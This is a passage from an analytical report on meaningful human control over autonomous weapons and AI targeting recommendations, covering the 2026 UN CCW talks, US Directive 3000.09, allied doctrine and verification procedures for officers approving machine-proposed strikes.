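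Miller discusses a similar anti-tank weapon that misidentifies vehicles slightly more often than a person would. The commander could confine it to a stretch of road far from any town, choose hours with little traffic and set up roadblocks. Closer to a town, the commander might need to add no-fire areas or human supervision, and decide in advance whether the weapon should stop attacking if the enemy jams its link to the supervisor.

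None of the definitions sets a maximum duration or area, but a calculation with invented numbers shows why such limits matter. Suppose the munition mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank, the errors are independent and no real tank appears. On a road with 30 civilian vehicles an hour, the chance of at least one mistake is about 3 per cent in a one-hour flight and 0.5 per cent in a ten-minute flight. At the edge of a town with 600 vehicles an hour, the chance in a one-hour flight is about 45 per cent. The weapon and its user are the same in each case, which supports Article 36's claim that a longer duration and a larger area mean less control in equally complex surroundings.

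The 90-second officer has more formal power than the munition's user, since nothing happens without the officer's consent, but meets several definitions of meaningful human control less well. Article 36 would ask why the system proposed this target, and a score of 0.94 doesn't explain that. Horowitz and Scharre allow the officer to rely on the partner's intelligence cell, but their third component is harder to meet because Australia's published doctrine doesn't define how to handle such a recommendation. Tracing fails in almost exactly the way that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, because the officer expects to answer for the strike but doesn't understand the model, and the people who built it may understand it but not expect to answer for an Australian strike.

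The ICRC's limits and Miller's test don't apply to the officer, because a person approves the strike. Only the ordinary duty to verify the target remains. Blanchard and Bruun argue that passive approval turns a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon in practice. If so, the ICRC's limits would apply to the officer, but only after the approvals had become reflexive.

### Whether the phrase is too vague to be law

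Even supporters of meaningful human control worry that the concept is vague. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook calls the standard useless and potentially harmful unless it is refined, but wants to apply a refined version to all weapons.

Article 36 replies that critics focus too much on the adjective, since "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states agreed on what it involves. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) also treat the phrase as a placeholder and try to give it more precise content, drawn from the legal and ethical arguments against letting machines select and attack targets.

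IHL already relies on vague words, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" civilian harm, but military manuals, state declarations and judgments such as the one against Galić have given them some content over decades. "Meaningful human control" has no comparable record, and a soldier could not tell from the phrase alone whether it permits the hour-long munition. The phrase can serve as a treaty's aim, but the treaty would also need rules that a soldier can apply, such as the ICRC's limits on targets and places.

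### Whether it adds anything to existing law

Horowitz and Scharre describe two views of meaningful human control. One treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they comply with existing law. The other treats it as an additional requirement, which could make a weapon illegal even if people could use it while following all the other rules. Critics of the second view ask what problem the extra rule would solve if the other rules were already being followed.

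Commanders must assess distinction, proportionality and precautions for each attack, but the law doesn't fix how large an attack can be. The NGO Article 36 warns that as weapons operate for longer and over wider areas, armies may be tempted to treat a whole campaign as one attack. Suppose a swarm makes 55 strikes in a month. Fifty destroy valuable targets and harm no civilians, while each of the other five destroys one supply truck and kills four civilians. Judged as one attack, 20 civilian deaths for 55 targets may look proportionate, even if each of the five strikes on trucks would have been unlawful on its own. Article 36 adds that legal reviews of new weapons can't prevent this, because the reviewers would be using the same broad definition of an attack.

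This is a good reason for an explicit rule, and the British doctrine note shows that at least one defence ministry did not read existing law as requiring a human decision on each attack. The case for Miller's version, by contrast, is that it leaves commanders' duties much as they are and turns them into design requirements. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unforeseeable fault, Miller thinks the commander has probably not broken the law, but must find out why it happened before relying on that type of bomb again. That investigation would fail for an AI weapon whose behaviour nobody can reconstruct, so the commander would have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

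### Whether it asks more than ordinary weapons allow

Horowitz and Scharre object that some versions of the requirement for meaningful human control would outlaw weapons that nobody considers controversial. People have attacked places they could not fully see since the catapult, and nobody can call back a stone from a sling. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. If meaningful control has rarely existed in war, its absence does little to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones.

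The objection is convincing against ICRAC's demands for full awareness and a means of aborting every attack. It is weaker against Article 36, which asks only for "adequate" information. An artillery crew may be unsure where a shell will land, but the shell doesn't search for other targets in flight, and it lands within a minute or so. The user of the loitering munition doesn't know which vehicle it will strike, or when. A requirement that became stricter as the time, the area and the number of possible targets increased would add little to the artillery crew's existing legal duties, but a lot to those of the munition's user.

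### Whether it ignores the recommendation

Much of the debate concerns the moment when a weapon selects and attacks a target. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, 2016) defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The ICRC's 2025 paper on autonomous weapons excludes decision-support systems, which the ICRC addresses separately. An army could therefore comply with the proposed limits on autonomous weapons and still have people approve machine-generated target lists, spending 20 seconds on each name.

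The criticism applies more to these proposals than to the original idea. In 2013, Article 36 asked for information on why any specific object had become a proposed target, and its 2016 premise about the "fire" button concerns a person who responds to a computer. Tracking and tracing also cover the interfaces and software that shape a decision. But states that negotiate only about weapons could easily leave out this part of the idea.

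People approved the strike on the school in Minab, so it would have passed any test that requires only that a human select the target. Article 36's requirement of adequate information about the target area would have been harder to meet, because the site's label in the database was years out of date. To cover such cases, a definition would have to require that the person who approves a target can find out what the recommendation is based on and has the time and means to check it against another source.

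## What states have agreed on human control in the UN weapons talks

After more than a decade of talks in Geneva, states agreed in September 2026 on a non-binding text that describes autonomous weapons and lists ways for people to control them. It covers only weapons that can engage targets without human intervention, so it leaves out most people who approve a machine's recommendation.

### The Convention and its expert group

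The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol. But the Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new measure (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*).

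In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed, and in 2019 the parties endorsed its 11 guiding principles. One is that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another is that the interaction between people and machines should ensure the weapon's use complies with international law. Neither specifies what a person must know or do before an attack.

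In 2023 the parties gave the group the more demanding task of agreeing by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty or something weaker, such as a declaration. The group met for 30 days over three years. During the second session in 2024, its Dutch Chair, Robert in den Bosch, put states' proposals into a "rolling text", which guided the rest of the talks.

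### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

By December 2025 the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed on a draft, *Rolling text* (2025), that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft did not include the word "meaningful". "Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary, so a ship's crew at sea may need less than a unit attacking a town.

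In the group's last week of talks, the Chair proposed changing the phrase to "control and human judgement". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one session, records the arguments. Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that a person must continuously control the weapon while it operates. It said people can also exercise judgement when they design a weapon, set its limits, plan a mission and decide to activate the weapon. The United Kingdom added that human mechanisms are only one of the many kinds of control that armed forces use.

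Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new. Panama replied that after ten years of discussion human control was neither new nor vague, and that without it nobody could determine who was legally responsible for a violation. Human Rights Watch wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgement" and "control". The new word order seems to have prevailed, since a statement from Türkiye on the last day and the Chair's later summary both use it. The new phrase still requires human judgement, but it makes it easier to count a boundary programmed into a weapon as control, even if nobody is watching.

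Another proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but even the ICRC, which wants much stricter rules, agreed that it doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. The person who activates an autonomous weapon may therefore have to exercise most of their control before launch.

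The group officially adopted its final report on Friday 4 September. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Delegates finished in the early hours of Saturday because the Chair had proposed "stopping the clock", a diplomatic device that keeps the official date unchanged.

### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still fit this description if a person had set the parameters of its targets, or if someone used it only to injure people or damage objects.

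On the last day, the Chair read out the group's understanding of the final version, according to a United Nations transcript. The test is what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. A Patriot battery therefore counts even when its crew is using the manual mode, because it can also fire automatically.

The Chair also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", meaning a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves identified, such as a particular formation. The text covers a weapon that is given only a category, such as "tanks", and finds the individual vehicles itself. It therefore covers the loitering munition that hunts for tanks for an hour, but apparently not a swarm sent against one formation of tanks that reconnaissance has found. The Chair's explanation leaves it unclear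 whether the exception still applies if the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, as does the similar wording of the US directive.

### The prohibitions

The December draft prohibited autonomous weapons in all circumstances if they cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibited using them against civilians, or using them if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances.

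The ban on unpredictable effects has the most direct consequences for an operator. Suppose an operator has a munition that flies for an hour and no idea how many civilian vehicles use the road below. The operator cannot anticipate how likely the munition is to hit one, so should not launch it, even if launching it over an empty desert would be lawful.

A fourth prohibition covered making, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The Chair removed it on 3 September. According to another United Nations transcript, the Chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, but that "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

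### What an operator would do and what the state would provide

The December draft listed five measures for human judgement and control that states "should ensure", but a state can carry out most of them only through the people who use the weapon.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it implies for the people using the weapon | What the state would provide |
|---|---|---|
| A responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations | Judge whether the weapon's attacks would be lawful | A clear assignment of that task |
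| Effects that users can anticipate and control, including through limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Set suitable limits for each use | A weapon that can keep to them |
| No significant change to the mission's parameters without human intervention | Decide on any such change | Software that cannot make the change alone |
| Timely deactivation, or a way for the weapon to destroy or disable itself | Stop the weapon when necessary, if it can be stopped | The mechanism |
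| A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Keep the weapon away from other places and objects | Rules and equipment that enforce both |

Other measures in the draft applied only to states. States should review the legality of new weapons and important modifications, test weapons in realistic conditions, train operators, provide interfaces that people can understand, and reduce automation bias. They must also have ways to investigate possible violations of IHL. Under one provision, both states and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons.

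The draft of July 2026 still included the first four measures on control but no longer included the restriction to military objects. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the last session, lists the four measures as components of paragraph 36. During the last week, the Chair's suggestions also left out the limit on the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Ireland, Egypt and others asked for it to be restored.

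States disagreed about whether all the measures were required. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" risked turning essential safeguards into options. The ICRC argued that every measure was necessary for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. It also pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. A commander could limit a munition to a whole province for a month, which would barely restrict its use.

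The final version is weaker than the July draft in several respects. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch also reports that it now refers only to IHL, not to all international law. The Chair's later summary mentions "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is slightly wider than IHL and arguably includes some human rights law.

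The dropped explainability requirement would have given operators a reason to expect a weapon whose choices they could examine. The Chair had already softened a related requirement on 3 September. The earlier draft would have required states to ensure that people understood the weapon's capabilities and effects, whereas the revised draft required only that these could be understood. A state might meet the revised requirement by providing a good manual, even if the operator had never had time to read it.

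### Whether the text goes beyond existing law

Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation of the text. It said that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. It reads "must" as referring to a state's existing obligations, which differ for states outside Additional Protocol I, such as Türkiye. It also said that accepting the text did not mean accepting its rules as customary law. Türkiye added that the rule on mission parameters allows autonomous navigation and self-protection within limits that a person has authorised.

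Türkiye's statement does not bind other states, but Türkiye is right that a non-binding report creates no new obligations. Lawyers may still cite the report in court as evidence of how states understand existing law. Türkiye seems to have made its remark about customary law to prevent this.

The ICRC partly agrees with Türkiye that control over a weapon's effects is part of existing law, but sees this as a reason to add more rules. In its August *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it urged states to adopt the July draft as a basis for negotiations and named two rules that the draft lacked. One was a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of attacking civilians, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. It also warns that police forces,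 armed groups and criminals might acquire them.

The other missing rule would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It would help operators more than any measure still on the list, because they could apply it without estimating probabilities or predicting how a building's use might change.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

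The Chair told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the expert group had recommended that the Convention's Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work would continue. The conference met in Geneva in November. By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument, 70 of them parties to the Convention. Those 70 are about 55 per cent of the parties, enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

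In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution in which a larger group of states, 163 according to the ICRC, called for negotiating an instrument. A year earlier, a General Assembly resolution had asked the Convention's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The Assembly can adopt such resolutions by majority, but they cannot oblige the parties to negotiate.

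Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument at the Review Conference. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed on a compromise. According to Anews, the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and will recommend its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

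The opponents' reasons differ. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines, and that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgement even in the non-binding text. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies and it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It called human control important but wanted each state to choose the form. Israel's comments in September were more about wording that might imply continuous supervision or bring in obligations from outside IHL.

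Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) had predicted that opponents of a treaty might welcome consensus on the elements because it would keep the talks inside the Convention indefinitely. The November mandate fits that prediction fairly well, although a group that has to develop an instrument has less room to delay than one that only has to discuss its elements. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the Convention, as states did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither of those treaties.

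### The person who approves a recommendation

As insiders described them, Lavender and Maven only proposed targets for people to approve and could not carry out attacks themselves, so the measures on human judgement and control would not have applied to them. Nor would the measures apply to the model behind the 0.94 score, unless it is connected to a weapon that can fire without the officer.

The Chair's emphasis on capability narrows the gap a little. If software and a missile launcher form one system, and a commander can switch off the approval step, the text covers the system even while a person approves each target. But an army can keep a system outside the text by making the approval step permanent, even if each approver has only 20 seconds to decide. Blanchard and Bruun's argument that passive approval turns decision support into an autonomous weapon would close this gap, but the text's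 characterisation depends on whether a system can act without a person, not on how carefully the person checks the target.

The December draft would have states reduce automation bias and provide interfaces that people can understand. These are some of the most useful measures, but they cover only the equipment of someone who activates a munition. They would help someone who reviews a list of recommended targets all night at least as much.

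### Other international agreements on military AI

Several broader initiatives cover decision-support systems. General Assembly resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Those areas include the work of people who approve the recommendations of decision-support systems. States then held their first informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes these exchanges as a possible start for a permanent forum, but predicts difficulty because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

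The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to addressing the approver's situation. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. They also agree that personnel should take appropriate care and that senior officials should oversee the applications with the most serious consequences. An officer could cite the declaration when asking for training on the partner's model. But it is a political commitment, and neither Russia nor China had endorsed it by October 2024.

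The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar commitments. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that covers decision support and calls for appropriate human involvement. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China both declined.

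None of these documents specifies how much time an approver must have to review a target, what evidence the approver must see, or who must slow the flow of targets when they arrive faster than people can check them. An approver's binding duties under international law still come mainly from the rules on precautions, which apply whether a machine or a colleague proposed the target.

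## What national military rules require of operators

International law gives the person who approves a machine's recommendation only a general duty to take precautions. A military can set more exact rules for its own forces, such as what evidence an operator must see, who must confirm it and what to do when time runs out. Published rules seldom include this detail. They set out detailed duties for the people who design, test and approve weapons, but hold operators only to a broad standard such as "appropriate care".

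### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 edition. The directive gives different duties to designers, commanders and operators.

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A trained operator must be able to understand the weapon's controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or stop or ask the operator for more input. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data sources, which the UN text of September 2026 does not require. The military departments must also test the weapon against an enemy who adapts to it, and certify that its operators are trained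 to use it with appropriate care.

Commanders must use a weapon in ways that match its design, testing and approval. If the Pentagon has approved a munition to hunt warships at sea, a commander who wants to use it against vehicles on a coastal road would probably need a new approval. The software might work there, but the existing approval covers different targets and surroundings. This duty also protects operators, who would otherwise have to judge for themselves whether test results from the sea apply on land.

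The directive gives operators the shortest list of duties. Like the people who authorise or direct a weapon's use, they must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, weapon safety rules and their rules of engagement (the orders on when and how they may use force). The directive doesn't define appropriate care or set a procedure for verifying a target. For a Phalanx crew, appropriate care presumably includes confirming that no civilian aircraft is nearby, but the crew would have to infer that duty from the law of war.

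The directive's safeguards also focus on reducing "unintended engagements", in which a weapon strikes people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. In Minab, the missiles apparently hit the building that planners had selected, but the planners were wrong about what it was. A weapon that passed every test in the directive could still carry out such an attack.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person in the loop. It allows such weapons and explains how to get one approved. Three senior officials must agree before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. Some weapons are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need. Horowitz, the official responsible for the 2023 edition, told reporters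 that it did not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, according to an earlier paper from the think tank CSIS, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, and it does not appear in the 2023 directive either.

A person can exercise the required judgement before activation, by choosing the weapon, the place and the time. Just Security explains that the standard doesn't demand constant control. In 2016 the US mission to the UN described it as deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. That flexibility makes sense for a ship under missile attack, but an operator who asks for more time on a less urgent target can find little support in the directive.

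Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the judgement over the use of force must be a person's. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2023 edition removed the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but also defined an operator as a person. An AI agent that supervises a weapon is therefore not its operator under the directive.

The directive covers only weapon systems, which is the more serious gap for people who approve recommendations. A program that only proposes targets, as Maven reportedly did before the Minab strike, seems to fall outside it. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, are broader. They require personnel to exercise appropriate judgement and care and to remain responsible for their use of AI, but they don't specify a check either.

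### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly meant to speed up the use of AI in national security. It calls for systems that people can monitor and correct and that respect the chain of command. It doesn't mention a person in the loop or a duty to verify targets. More usefully for operators, it gives officials 120 days to create a training curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities.

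Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. In a letter to the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents that start with a targeting recommendation.

The deadline was 3 September. No new directive had become public by early December, so the 2023 edition is still the latest public version. The Pentagon may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

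CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) urges the Pentagon to extend the directive's definition to the software that directs drones and chooses their targets. CSIS expects the change to cover any AI agent whose actions can lead to destruction, but the proposed wording still applies only to an agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that needs a person to click before every strike could remain outside the definition, even if the click takes two seconds.

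### The revised targeting doctrine

The US joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026, and Bloomberg described it in a June report that NDTV republished. The document isn't classified, but the latest public edition dates from 2018.

A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current systems as initiated by humans. It predicts a change to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. If an officer's role changes from approving attacks to monitoring them, doing nothing may no longer prevent an attack, and the officer may have to intervene in time to stop it.

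The chapter is about future possibilities and doesn't itself put such systems into service. The "actions" could include moving a sensor as well as firing a weapon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This assurance goes further than the directive, but a press statement is not a rule that an operator could rely on. According to AP, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, has described another possible future, in which AI would determine the targets and people would need confidence that it would use violence only where they intended. That confidence would have to come mostly from testing, since nobody would choose each target.

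The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever automated tools they use. Bloomberg found that the doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but supplies none. Operators therefore have no clear standard for how much reliance is too much.

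One passage suggests that AI could corroborate information by comparing data on a target from several platforms. This could be an independent check if, for example, a drone's video and a satellite's radar image both show a missile launcher, but it would add little if the platforms had all copied the same old label from one database. Some targeting experts hope that software will check targets against public sites such as Google Maps and report any anomalies to a person, which would at least bring in a source from outside the military's records.

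On the day Bloomberg published its report, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said it was building a network of AI agents that would give commanders better information faster while keeping human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

A network of AI agents could make an independent check harder. Suppose one agent finds a vehicle, another identifies it as a launcher and a third recommends a weapon. An officer sees three agents that appear to agree, but the third may have relied on the second one's identification. To know how many independent sources there are, the officer would need to see what evidence each agent used.

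### The 2027 defence bill

Congress may turn parts of the directive into law through the annual defence bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stricter than the directive, which only requires designers to make such judgement possible.

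The draft also lists what the systems must provide:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- adequate monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection

The committee also wanted a repository of failures and near misses, and a ban on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The records of target selection would be particularly valuable after a disputed strike, because investigators could see why a system had proposed a person or building. But none of these provisions gives an approver a minimum amount of time or requires a second source. Much of the testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

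The House Armed Services Committee's version deals more directly with approvers. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a big change. He said that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to follow how an AI system reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, supported oversight but worried that the restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the technology improved.

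Congress hadn't settled the bill by early December. A Senate vote to begin debate failed by 50 to 46 in July (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). The House passed its version by 216 to 212 on 22 July, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). In November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. Both bills expire on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take control of Congress. The Senate committee's AI provisions could well return even if this bill fails, because Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which most of them were based, is in line to chair the committee.

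The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command and wants it operating by October 2027. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress may not back the command in the defence bill. But the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act, according to a Pentagon memo of 30 November reported in Vincent's (2026) *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo also set a 4 December deadline for directing the services on robotics career fields. The Pentagon may therefore be training a new group of specialist operators before it publishes the updated directive.

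### Britain, NATO, Australia and other countries

America's allies use similar language. The standard in JSP 936, the British military's AI policy of November 2024, is "appropriate human oversight", as quoted by The Cove. Wider British defence policy refers to meaningful human control, achieved through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's 2021 principles, last revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. Australia's policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles, and proportionate controls.

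These standards make a person responsible but do not specify what that person must check. A British approver has to find those requirements in the 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict, and an Australian approver in Article 57 and general targeting doctrine.

In its reply to the Lavender reports, Israel's military described a much more explicit duty, which requires an analyst to examine each target independently. This is the strictest rule in this comparison, but its use in practice is also the most disputed. The military has not published the directives behind its statement, and the officers' accounts contradict it.

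China's public position concerns weapons more than operators. At the UN talks, China has accepted autonomous weapons that always remain under human control and that people can suspend at any time. Belgium favours a treaty, and in 2018 its parliament asked the government to keep fully autonomous weapons out of the Belgian forces. Neither country's position includes guidance on how an officer should verify a recommended target.

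| Rule | Standard | Who must meet it | Express duty to check each target independently | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgement and care | Designers, commanders and operators | No | Internal directive |
| US targeting doctrine, 2026 | Caution about over-reliance on AI | Commanders and their forces | None reported | Doctrine, not released |
| British JSP 936 | Appropriate human oversight | Defence staff | Not in the standard itself | Ministry policy |
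| NATO principles | Appropriate judgement and care, clear human responsibility | Member states | Not in the standard itself | Shared policy |
| Australian AI policy, 2026 | Lawfulness, values, proportionate controls | Defence staff | None specific to AI recommendations | Department policy |
| Israeli directives | Independent examination of each target | Analysts | Yes, by the military's account | Unpublished directives |

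Every rule in the table except Israel's leaves independent verification to general IHL. Operators still have a legal duty to verify, but a written procedure is easier to train for, and a junior officer can point to it when someone tells them to hurry.

MeriTalk reports that Pentagon rules in force since September require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to code that is critical for safety or security. The rules also require teams to record which models they used. A Pentagon programmer therefore has a clearer published duty to check a machine's output than an officer who approves targets proposed by a machine.

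### Five procedures for a 90-second decision

The Cove proposes that Australia publish a separate standard for each combination of targeting phase, tempo and role of AI. Five phases, three tempos and three roles make 45 combinations, and The Cove leaves the content of all 45 standards to the military. It also suggests five draft procedures that units could try in the meantime. The case of the officer with 90 seconds and a score of 0.94 is a good test of these procedures.

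In the confidence call-and-response, the operator reads out the recommendation, the score, the name of the model and any warning about the source of its data. The commander acknowledges each item before authorising the strike. This might take 15 seconds. It would make the commander less likely to overlook that the model comes from a partner, but the procedure doesn't verify the target, because everything the operator reads out comes from the system.

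A bias flag marks recommendations whose training data is suspect because its origin is unknown, a partner supplied it, or someone recently updated the model. The officer's target would get a flag, which adds paperwork and possibly a later review but does not stop the strike. If a unit uses a partner's model every night, every target will carry the flag, and people will soon stop noticing it.

Under the second-pair-of-eyes rule, another authority must agree to a strike above a set threshold, such as a high risk to civilians. A partner's recommendation can also trigger the rule, so it could apply here. In Skitka's experiments a second crew member did not reduce errors, and the value of a second check depends heavily on what the second person looks at. Suppose the score is accurate and the target has a 94 per cent chance of being correct. If the second officer reads the same screen and approves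 99 per cent of correct targets and 97 per cent of wrong ones, approval raises that probability only to 94.1 per cent. If the second officer studies live imagery instead, and approves 95 per cent of correct targets and 20 per cent of wrong ones, approval raises it to 98.7 per cent.

The legal officer's script comes closest to an express duty of independent verification. It has five questions:

1. Can we tell that this is a lawful target from verification that is independent of the AI?
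2. Is the attack proportionate, given the estimate of civilian harm?
3. Where did the data come from, and which flags apply?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement allow the strike, whatever the partner's standard?
5. What would you ask if you had ten more seconds?

The fourth question would replace the officer's improvised question about whose standard applied. The first is the most important, and the answer again depends on whether the model used the partner cell's intelligence. The legal officer has 30 seconds, or six seconds a question, and may well have to answer "I don't know". The Cove doesn't specify what should happen then, so the unit's own procedure would have to. If the building is normally a home, the Protocol's presumption of civilian use already suggests not authorising the strike.

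The last procedure is to review each AI-recommended strike afterward and record the model, the score, the evidence used to verify the target and any flags. This can't help the officer tonight, but it could eventually show whether targets scored 0.94 are correct 94% of the time. If they are, about 12 of 200 such strikes would hit the wrong target. A headquarters that found 30 would know that the model was overconfident. It would learn almost nothing from the seven targets on tonight's list. It would also have to investigate who was hit, not just whether the missile landed where it should.

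The procedures must also all fit into the same 90 seconds. If the call-and-response takes 15 seconds, the legal script 30 and the second officer 30, only 15 are left to question the partner and decide. Staff could do some of this in parallel. They could also begin before the recommendation reaches the officer, because the target had been on the headquarters' list since the previous shift. If they still run out of time and the target is not an immediate threat, the officer can let the 90 seconds pass. The Cove notes that a commander may say no.

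## Superior orders when the instruction comes from a machine

Refusing to carry out a strike is harder once a commander has ordered it. If a soldier obeys and the strike turns out to be a war crime, they may plead superior orders, arguing that they acted because a superior told them to. International law accepts this plea only in narrow circumstances, and lawyers developed it for orders between people. A soldier who acted on a machine's instruction has to identify a person or government whose authority was behind the instruction. Even then, the plea fails if the order was plainly illegal.

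### From Nuremberg to the Rome Statute

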